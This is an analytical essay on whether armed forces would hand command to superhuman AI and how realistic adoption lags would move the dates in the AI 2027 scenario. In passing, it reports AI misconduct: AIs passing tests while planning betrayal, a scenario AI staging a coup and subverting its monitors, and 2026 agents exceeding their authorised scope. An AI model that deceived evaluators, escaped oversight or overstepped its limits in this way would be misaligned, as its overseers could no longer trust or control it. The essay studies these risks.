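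A small research project can run on sixteen chips, but running a superhuman AI for every headquarters and drone unit would take a very large number of chips around the clock. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent already uses nearly all of China's computing power, so each chip given to the PLA would slow the research that keeps China in the race. The scenario doesn't show Beijing making this choice. The United States faces the same one, but with far more chips.

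The last obstacle is political. Most PLA units have a political commissar alongside the commander, and a Party committee makes the major decisions. An AI that gave orders would have to fit into this arrangement without weakening the Party's control of the army. *Situational Awareness* describes why a dictator might want one anyway, since a perfectly obedient robot army would never join a coup. Yet in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the AI that Chinese leaders have brought into their military secretly offers, within weeks, to betray them. Around 2030, it helps overthrow the Party in a coup carried out partly with drones.

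## Would commanders give authority to an AI they cannot verify?

Scenarios in which AI runs military operations avoid much of the retraining and reorganising that takes people years. But someone must first agree to hand over authority, as senior officers do in *AI 2027* about six months after superintelligence arrives. Armed forces would probably let a superhuman AI take over tasks that are too fast for people, such as missile defence and some cyber operations. They are much less likely to give it command of whole campaigns in peacetime, because no test could show how it would behave in a real war. American rules on human control would add little delay, since leaders could waive most of them within days or weeks.

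### Four degrees of delegation

The degrees of delegation differ in how much the AI does and in what happens if the human does nothing.

| Degree | What the AI does | If the human does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Describes the situation or sets out options | Nothing happens | A staff officer asks a chatbot about enemy supply routes |
| Recommendation with human approval | Proposes a specific action | Nothing happens | Maven suggests a target and an officer approves the strike |
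| Supervised action | Acts while a person watches and can stop it | The action goes ahead | A warship's missile defence in automatic mode |
| Independent command | Plans operations and gives orders to units | The campaign continues | None publicly known |

Even if an AI officially only makes recommendations, human approval can become a formality when there is too much to approve. Suppose the 20-person targeting cell of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had to check all 5,000 targets that Maven can reportedly help process in a day. If all 20 people worked a 12-hour shift and checked different targets, they would each have under three minutes per target.

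American targeting doctrine has begun to allow for AI that acts under human supervision. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text says that a human now starts each action, but that in later systems AI will start the action and a human will monitor it. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That statement can be consistent with the doctrine, because the new chapter is about the future.

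### What it means to verify a weapon

Testers verify a weapon by defining the conditions in which troops will use it, trying it repeatedly in those conditions and counting the failures. If the weapon fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% confidence upper limit on p of about 3/n. So 300 trials without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below 1%, but showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Nobody can fire that many interceptors, so testers combine a few live shots with many simulated ones.

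This works only if the trials resemble real use. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June order on military AI, requires systems to be both reliable and robust. A reliable system performs without failure under given conditions, while a robust one also maintains its performance outside the conditions its designers intended. War produces many such unintended conditions, so robustness matters more for command, and it is harder to test.

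Testers may not recognise a good decision by a system cleverer than they are. When the Go program AlphaGo played an unusual move against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, expert commentators initially thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo settled the question by winning the game a few hours later. But a general who follows an AI's recommendation to abandon a city can't find out whether defending it would have been worse.

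Second, the AI may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. Unlike a missile, current language models can sometimes distinguish a test from ordinary use. An AI that wanted to betray its makers would have good reason to pass every test and wait, so even a thousand successful trials would be little evidence that it was loyal.

In his interview with Rodriguez, Paul Scharre gives the example of an AI that warns of a surprise nuclear attack. It has no real attacks to learn from, and nobody can measure how accurate it is. If it reports a 70% chance of attack, the reasons it gives may not reflect how it reached that number. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system to predict an American first strike. KGB officers were rewarded for supplying it with reports, so it filled with worthless data.

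Officers don't always need to understand an AI to use it safely. An analyst can check a proposed target against a photograph even if the AI found it by a method the analyst could never match. Commanders can also limit the area, the time and the weapons that an AI controls, as they do with a warship's missile defence. These limits make supervised action much easier to accept than independent command. But an AI with superhuman hacking skills might get around limits that exist only in software.

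### Why officers might hand over authority

The usual argument that commanders would give such an AI authority starts with speed. Robert Work, who started Project Maven, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors used machines whose decisions were bad but faster. In such a race, each side delegates decisions to machines because the other has, even if neither wants to.

Some tasks leave almost no time for human approval. In The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, describes a planned interceptor in space that would hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. An officer would have to detect the launch, rule out a false alarm and approve the shot in that time, so the only practical decision left to the officer is whether to switch the system on. Planning a campaign takes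 days or weeks, so speed is a much weaker reason to delegate it.

Officers might also be impressed by an AI's results in simulations. If it had beaten every general in thousands of simulated campaigns, keeping the generals in charge would seem likely to cause more deaths. This argument would be persuasive even to people who knew that simulations leave things out, because human commanders are also untested against most enemies they might face. The United States hasn't fought a country as strong as China is now since 1945, so no serving general has shown that they can win such a war.

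Habit would probably matter more than any single demonstration. A commander who has accepted an AI's recommendations for a year, and regretted the times he didn't, will find it natural to stop checking the routine ones. Fear of blame would also encourage officers to defer to the AI. An officer who overruled an AI that usually outperforms officers, and then lost a battalion, would have a lot to explain, whereas one who followed it could point out that everyone else did too.

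Finally, political leaders can order commanders to give an AI authority. A president who believes that China has delegated its military operations to AI could give such an order, and officers must obey lawful orders. The decision then depends more on whether the president trusts AI than on what most officers think of it. China's leaders might give the order sooner, since they distrust their own officers' judgement.

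### Why they might refuse

Senior officers often insist that humans should stay in the loop. Scharre says this belief is strong in the US military, although it isn't official policy, and attributes it to a healthy scepticism about systems that sometimes get things wrong. Some of the commitment comes from combat experience. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former member of an Army Ranger platoon, uses a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan to argue for human judgement over autonomous weapons. His title is a reminder that people make fatal mistakes too, so the case for human judgement can't be that it is always accurate.

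Legal responsibility is another obstacle. A commander remains accountable for a strike even if an AI chose the target, and Trump's order keeps that responsibility with commanders at every level. Few officers would want to answer for thousands of decisions they had no time to review. Fear of prosecution would deter a cautious officer more than a president, who is a civilian and can't be court-martialled. A government could also protect officers by promising not to prosecute them for following an approved AI.

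Officers may also fear that they couldn't stop a war once it had started. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, didn't report it to his superiors as an attack, partly because he thought a real one would involve many more missiles. Scharre worries about what he calls a flash war, in which AI systems on both sides respond to each other faster than people can follow. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too violently, but two countries at war have no similar body to pause the fighting.

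A hidden flaw or act of sabotage could be worse still. The Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, listed enemy cyberattacks and infiltration of the supply chain among the possible causes of failure, FAS reported at the time. If an enemy corrupts an AI that commands every unit, all of its copies could fail together, whereas if an enemy bribes one general, the others can still resist. Trump's order directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or secretly alter an AI that troops depend on, a concern that the dispute with Anthropic had made more urgent. That would protect against outsiders but not against an AI with harmful aims of its own.

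Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a president expects a 50% chance of winning a war under human command and a 70% chance under an AI, and that a betrayal by the AI would be ten times as bad as losing the war. The extra 20 percentage points are then worth the risk only if the chance of betrayal is below 2%. By the earlier formula, to show that it was, testers would need about 150 trials in which the AI believed it could get away with betrayal and did not attempt it. If the president expected only a 10% chance of winning without the AI, and still 70% with it, a betrayal risk of up to 6% would be acceptable, so a desperate leader could reasonably delegate to an AI that a more secure leader should refuse to trust.

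### Experiments on people and models

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI.

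People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too readily, and this effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the experiment can't predict what a general would do in a war, but it suggests that a force could start out suspicious of AI and become overconfident after a little practice. Most officers had some experience of chatbots by 2026, but nobody has experience of a superhuman AI, so the expertise that seems to protect people from automation bias might not carry over to it.

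Real accidents also show people trusting automation too much. Scharre cites early fatal crashes in Teslas whose drivers relied on Autopilot. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 had trained crews, so training alone doesn't prevent this.

Paul Lushenko, an Army officer, surveyed senior officers at two American war colleges for *AI and the future of warfare* (2023) and found that they could support using AI-enabled weapons without trusting them. If that holds for more capable AI, distrust would be less of a barrier to adoption than it seems. But the survey asked about hypothetical weapons, and an officer who supports using an AI-guided drone may still refuse to take orders from an AI.

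War games can test how language models behave, which is only one of the things an officer would want to know. Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, had three language models play 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model chose to surrender. Payne did not have people play the same games, so the 95% can't be compared directly with a human rate.

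Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), giving the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to teams drawn from 214 national security experts and to older language models. The overall responses were fairly similar, but the models differed from the experts on individual actions. When the researchers told a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, its choices hardly changed.

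These results are a good reason not to put the tested models in charge of a crisis. They can't show how a superhuman AI would behave, because it might understand escalation far better than any of the players. They also complicate the argument from simulations, because a model that threatens nuclear war may do well in a game whose designers reward winning. An officer would have to decide whether the score measures good command. Winning thousands of such games would be strong evidence of an AI's skill but weak evidence that it shared its commander's aims.

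### What the rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Their design must leave the people who command and operate them able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapons use force. Senior officials must review a new autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt, as certain defences against incoming missiles are. Breaking Defense reported when the directive came out that it doesn't ban any particular weapon.

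It is unclear whether the directive covers an AI that commands other weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the directive's definition fits any software that selects targets and directs force, but that officials still apply it mainly to drones and munitions. It recommends that the Pentagon explicitly include command software. Otherwise, a superintelligence could enter headquarters as a planning tool and gradually take over decisions without a weapons review.

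Trump's order of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. Michael had told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war with Iran. Six months after the order, no revised version seems to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

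Congress could make human control harder to waive. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require ways to supervise and stop autonomous systems, along with records of how they chose targets. It would also ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But in the same bill, the committee urges the department to make the most of autonomous weapons. The bill hadn't passed the Senate by mid-November. It will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress agrees on a final version, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

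Existing commitments on nuclear weapons are mostly statements of policy. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress adopted a similar policy in the defence law for fiscal 2025, that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't provide for inspections or cover AI that analyses warnings or advises a leader to launch.

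Trump's June order removed another commitment. It rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with accompanying guidance that prohibited agencies from removing the human from nuclear decisions. The public text of the order doesn't mention nuclear weapons, although its classified annex might. Trump may not have wanted to relax nuclear control, but his order shows that a president can remove such a rule with one signature.

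The table gives a rough judgement of how fast leaders could waive each rule if they wanted to.

| Rule | Who could waive it | Shortest likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | The deputy defense secretary, for an urgent military need | Days |
| The directive's human-judgement requirement | The defense secretary, by issuing a new directive | Weeks |
| Presidential policy on nuclear control | The president | A day |
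| The nuclear policy in the fiscal 2025 law | Congress | Weeks in an emergency, otherwise months |
| The 2024 US–China statement | Either leader, by abandoning it | A day |
| The law of armed conflict | Nobody can lawfully waive it | Not applicable |

Reviews can also become faster. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials may also give temporary approval when tests show a manageable risk, and that commanders should count delay as a risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he reissued the memo in November. An AI that runs a campaign is much harder to assess than a weapon that shoots down small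 drones, so reviewers could finish assessing the weapon in 10 days but learn almost nothing about the AI in that time.

If leaders want to delegate, these rules would therefore delay them by at most a few months. The rules matter more when leaders disagree, because a general who opposes delegation can insist on a review, and an official who wants to delegate then has to sign a waiver and take responsibility.

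### After the agents broke out

In 2026, AI agents exceeded their authorised scope and broke into outside computer systems. These incidents are unusually direct evidence about verification, because the agents were capable enough to do damage and their developers had failed to predict or prevent what they did. Anyone deciding whether to give a similar agent control of weapons would have reason to hesitate.

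There is little public sign that officials did. On 30 September, after the summer's incidents, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army then ordered faster fielding of autonomous fires, meaning artillery and similar weapons, by fiscal 2028. Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for the new command two months after Hegseth proposed it.

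But these plans are mainly about drones and other uncrewed weapons, and officials may see little connection between them and a general-purpose agent that escapes from a test. The military has been more careful where it uses such agents. Army Cyber Command, for example, still had people supervising its agents in October. The incidents may have reinforced that caution, though nobody has published surveys of officials' views before and after them.

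An incident involving a weapon would probably have a larger effect. Steckler warns that trust will determine how widely armed forces use AI, and that careless delegation of lethal decisions could discourage adoption and put soldiers' lives at risk. The Senate committee's bill would create a central record of failures and near misses. The record might slow delegation at first but make it easier later if it showed that serious failures were rare.

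### When delegation is plausible

The scenarios are most believable when the AI has a narrow task that people can't do fast enough and commanders can limit the damage. A superhuman AI could plausibly take over, under supervision, the defence of a military network within months of getting access. The same is true of missile defences that already have an automatic mode. Attacks on enemy networks need a political decision, but leaders could approve a set of targets in advance.

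A country might plausibly let an AI command a whole campaign independently if it is already losing a major war, or has good evidence that its enemy is winning because it delegated command to an AI. This would be more likely if officers had spent several years working with weaker versions of the same AI. Even then, a government would probably expand the AI's authority one region or type of operation at a time, unless it had no time to do this gradually.

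*AI 2027* has few of these conditions. Its officers are at peace, the Pentagon has only run trials of older models, and much of the evidence about the Chinese threat comes from the AI that is asking for more authority. Half a year seems too short for officers to willingly let the AI command independently. A president who already relied on the AI every day could order them to anyway, and the rules would hardly delay him. Officers might also keep approving the AI's orders after they could no longer judge them, which would leave the AI running the campaign even though nobody had decided that it should.

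## What would realistic lags do to the scenario dates?

If past delays are a fair guide, the new weapons that both countries have by 2029 in the race ending of *AI 2027* would arrive between May 2029 and October 2032. AI would direct a connected force between late 2028 and the end of 2030, instead of in mid-2028. The ending depends mainly on AI research, cyber operations and the AI's influence over officials, and the dates for those would hardly change. These estimates come from a simple calculation with rough inputs, which readers can replace if they disagree with them.

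### The calculation

The date of military effect is the capability date plus the adoption lag L, counted along the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another. Suppose AI speeds up a share p of that time by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged. The new lag is:

L × ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much time they save by speeding up one part of a program.

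Suppose the lag is five years and AI does 60% of the work (p = 0.6) ten times as fast. The lag then falls to 5 × (0.4 + 0.06) = 2.3 years. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, so the military effect would come in about spring 2030 instead of December 2032. Nobody has measured p for an armed force, so the table shows how much the lag depends on it.

| Share of the lag that AI speeds up tenfold (p) | New lag | Date of military effect |
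|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | December 2032 |
| 0.3 | 3 years 8 months | August 2031 |
| 0.6 | 2 years 4 months | April 2030 |
| 0.8 | 1 year 5 months | May 2029 |
| 0.9 | 11 months | November 2028 |
| 1 | 6 months | June 2028 |

The speed-up factor s matters much less than p, the share of the work AI can do. If AI did its 60% of the work instantly, the lag would still be two years, less than four months shorter than with a tenfold speed-up. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 with a tenfold speed-up would save 11 months.

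*AI 2027* makes a similar calculation for AI research. In June 2027, OpenBrain improves its algorithms ten times as fast as it could without AI, but its computing power grows at the normal rate. Each normally contributes about half of AI progress, so overall progress is only about five times as fast. Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, but finishing a manual early can't make up for a missing radio, so speeding up half of an adoption lag tenfold would make the whole process only 1.8 times as fast.

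Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that factories could be converted five times faster, which would require p to be about 0.89 if s is 10. They cite, very sceptically, a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built a huge datacentre in about a tenth of the usual time. A fivefold speed-up would cut the lag in the five-year example to one year. That speed-up may be reasonable for a car plant, where AI can direct every worker, but an armed force also has to wait for test flights, exercises and official decisions.

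### When the clock starts

The capability date is at least as uncertain as the lag. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans during 2027, but the paper says this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. That year of progress could therefore take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

Its authors have changed their forecasts a lot since then. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave medians of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that real progress was going at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

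METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on 5 November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher, which would make human researchers unnecessary, would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development.

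The blogger thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's own median forecast for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. That shift of about three years is longer than most of the adoption lags calculated here.

Others dispute the new dates. Thezvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR measured only the automation of AI research. Going from automated AI research to AI that beats experts in every field might require data that is slow to collect. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. If these critics are right, the capability date and every date below move later by the same amount.

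The latest forecasts don't give a date for superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives four months after the superhuman AI researcher. If that gap holds and the researcher arrives in 2027, superintelligence would arrive between May 2027 and April 2028, a window that includes the scenario's original date of December 2027.

### Three cases

**Software on existing networks.** The Pentagon aims to deploy new models within a month of their release, which is plausible for a new version of a model already on GenAI.mil. A new supplier might wait 18 months for security approval, and its model might then take another six months to spread as widely as GenAI.mil did. If AI doesn't speed up the process, the lag is therefore 1 to 24 months.

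**AI that directs a connected force.** The low value is 16 months, which is how long the Army took to get from a battalion's test of its new network, NGC2, to a mock battle with a whole division. This assumes that a division that already has the network would need about as long to go from first trying an AI commander to a full exercise. The high value is 57 months, from December 2027 to September 2032, when the Army hopes to finish connecting its divisions and corps.

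**New autonomous weapons at scale.** The Air Force's uncrewed combat jet, the CCA, took 26 months to go from the choice of designs to a production order. The low value assumes existing factories build the first 150 aircraft in that time. The high value of 90 months is a 22-month wait for ordinary budget funding plus the 68 months the Air Force has planned for its first 150 CCAs.

The table uses a tenfold speed-up throughout. The share p is a judgement in each case. It is 0.6 for software, because much of the approval work is checking code and preparing documents, and 0.4 for the other two cases, because radios, test flights and field exercises take up more of the time.

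| Case | Lag without AI's help | Lag with it | Military effect, from December 2027 | Military effect, from the latest forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software on existing networks | 1 to 24 months | 2 weeks to 11 months | December 2027 to November 2028 | May 2027 to March 2029 |
| AI directing a connected force | 16 to 57 months | 10 to 36 months | October 2028 to December 2030 | March 2028 to February 2031 |
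| New autonomous weapons | 26 to 90 months | 17 to 58 months | May 2029 to October 2032 | October 2028 to February 2033 |

The latest date for a connected force in the last column accounts for the Army having less of its network left to build by April 2028.

The race ending dates new weapons to between January and September 2029, which is possible because it fits the low end of the range. But the low end requires money from the first day, factories that are ready to start, and tests that find no serious fault. It also leaves out the time that military units need to learn to use the weapons. An arms race would probably push all three cases towards their low values, just as top priority shortened the lag for the armoured trucks in Iraq, although companies already knew how to build those.

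The weapons case also counts only 150 aircraft, far fewer than the arsenals in the scenario, and a much larger force would need new plants. Anduril's plant took about 18 months to produce its first aircraft. At five times that speed, a new plant would take less than four months, and factories would no longer be the main constraint.

None of these lags includes the time leaders need to decide whether to trust the AI. A president could hand over command in a day or refuse for years, and the formula can't predict which.

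In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, factories are making new drones and missiles by May 2028, a month after superintelligence. With the same lag of 17 to 58 months, these weapons would arrive between September 2029 and February 2033, at least 14 months after that ending's treaty of July 2028. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence by 2030. Counting from December 2030, new weapons would arrive between May 2032 and October 2035. He could still be right that the American arsenal becomes obsolete in the early 2030s, but its replacements might not start arriving until the middle of the decade.

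### Which events move?

The next table applies the lags to the main events of the race ending, counting from its original date.

| Event | Date in the scenario | Date with realistic lags |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | August to December 2027 | No change |
| AI carries out cyberattacks | From November 2027 | Days to months later |
| AI advises most senior officials | Early 2028 | Usually weeks later, up to 11 months on secret networks |
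| AI directs military operations | Mid-2028 | October 2028 to December 2030 |
| New weapons exist in quantity | January to September 2029 | May 2029 to October 2032 |
| The two countries agree to end their build-up | 2029 | Possibly as late as 2032 |
| AI kills almost everyone | Mid-2030 | Depends on the robot economy |

Realistic lags would not change the scenario's dates for AI research, because OpenBrain does it in its own datacentres. They would delay cyber operations and advice only a little, because neither needs factories or mass retraining.

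If the weapons arrived later, the military balance would also change later. The deal might be delayed too, because both sides agree to it after filling their arsenals. But the two superintelligences propose the terms and have already agreed to support each other against humans. They could recommend a deal before the weapons existed, perhaps as a way to avoid the expense of building them.

The ending depends very little on the armed forces. In mid-2030 the AI releases biological weapons in major cities and uses drones to kill the few survivors. By then both governments trust it, and it has a robot economy that can run without people. No army has to adopt the biological weapons, write doctrine for them or train anyone to use them. According to the scenario, December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control, at least a year before the new weapons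 appear.

A slower build-up of the robot economy could still delay the scenario's ending. If factories took two more years to convert, the AI would have to keep people alive longer to maintain its datacentres and power plants. It could wait, because in the scenario it prioritises success far above speed.

Some forecasters think AI could become dangerous without being adopted by a military. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as expecting that AI that had rapidly improved itself could "very quickly develop novel weapons" and easily defeat humanity. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) thinks a swarm of AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He lists hacking, persuasion, drones and new weapons among AI's possible advantages. An AI acting for itself would avoid budgets, safety reviews and doctrine,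 so most of L would disappear. It would still have to make weapons or take over someone else's, which is harder for a fleet of drones than for a virus.

Military lags could affect whether the ending happens. Human physical power helps deter the AI from a coup in December 2027. If AI didn't direct military operations until the end of 2030, people would have up to two and a half more years with forces that could act against it. But they would first have to notice the danger, and by mid-2028 the AI has completely subverted the systems OpenBrain uses to monitor it.

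### Who is slower?

If the United States and China face the same delay, the contest comes later but the leader stays ahead. Unequal delays can change who leads, because the leader's advantage in fielded weapons is its lead in the laboratory, plus the rival's adoption lag, minus its own.

In the race ending, China is three months behind in November 2027. Suppose both countries start with the five-year lag from the first example, and AI does 60% of the American work ten times as fast. If AI could do 70% of the Chinese work at the same speed, perhaps because the Party can give orders to both laboratories and factories, China's lag would be 5.4 months shorter than America's. China would then field its weapons more than two months before the United States, despite inventing them later. If AI could do only 50% of the Chinese work, perhaps because purged officers hid the system's faults, America's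 lead would grow from three months to more than eight.

With a three-year lead, the longest that Aschenbrenner considers, the United States would field its weapons first even if the PLA had no lag, because the American lag in this example is 2.3 years.

Unequal lags are most likely for hardware. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* notes that the United States makes only hundreds or thousands of each type of missile a year, and that some cost millions of dollars each. China is ahead in additive manufacturing (3D printing), which could help a factory switch to a new design. These are reasons to expect China to produce weapons faster, but not to learn to use them faster.

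Even equal lags could erase a short lead if research slows while the armed forces are adopting AI. *AI 2027* gives an example where AI makes research 100 times as fast, so progress that would have taken people five to ten years takes 18 to 37 days, after which diminishing returns set in. If the leader reached such a limit, a rival three months behind could catch up long before either side had new weapons. Their relative strength would then depend on their factories and armed forces.

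A RAND report on "decisive economic advantage" describes the opposite possibility. An early lead in AGI lasts when better AI, real-world use and reinvestment reinforce each other and keep widening the gap. RAND's argument is about economies, but it suggests that the country that deploys AI first could gain more than the country that invents it first.

### Between seeing a weapon and facing it

With realistic lags, a rival could know for 17 to 58 months that the United States had superintelligence before facing the weapons the AI designed. In the race ending, this interval lasts 13 to 21 months.

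In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments both consider what to do before the balance of power changes. In August 2027 the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese datacentres. Chinese hawks want action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips. Diplomats on both sides also consider a treaty. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on the same problem published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, discusses whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself.

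A longer interval could make war less likely by giving the two sides time to negotiate. Large datacentres are hard to hide, and nuclear treaties offer a starting point for inspections. The rival may also expect to catch up, or doubt that the leader can turn its AI into working weapons, and so see no need to risk a war. Meanwhile, existing nuclear weapons still deter both sides. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a report arguing that some of the logic of mutual assured destruction also applies to AGI.

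It could also make war more likely, because the rival knows its position is about to get worse. Suppose Chinese leaders think they have a 40% chance of winning a war now but only 10% once the new American weapons are in service. The United States might promise not to exploit its future strength, but China has no way to enforce that promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. If China expects a later settlement to reflect its 10% chance, it does better by fighting now whenever its losses from the war would be worth less than 30% of what is at stake.

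A war between nuclear powers would probably do far more damage than that, so a deliberate full-scale attack seems unlikely. Sabotaging a datacentre or blockading Taiwan would do less damage at first, and leaders might wrongly believe they could keep the fighting limited.

The length of the interval also affects the risk of war. An interval of one to five years, which includes almost all of the range calculated here, is long enough to plan a war and short enough that leaders would fear waiting. If it lasted only a few weeks, the rival would hardly have time to prepare an attack. Over twenty years, the balance would shift slowly enough for the two sides to keep adjusting their agreements. One to five years is also enough time to negotiate a treaty, but in the race ending the United States turns down China's offers in 2027 because it thinks it is winning.
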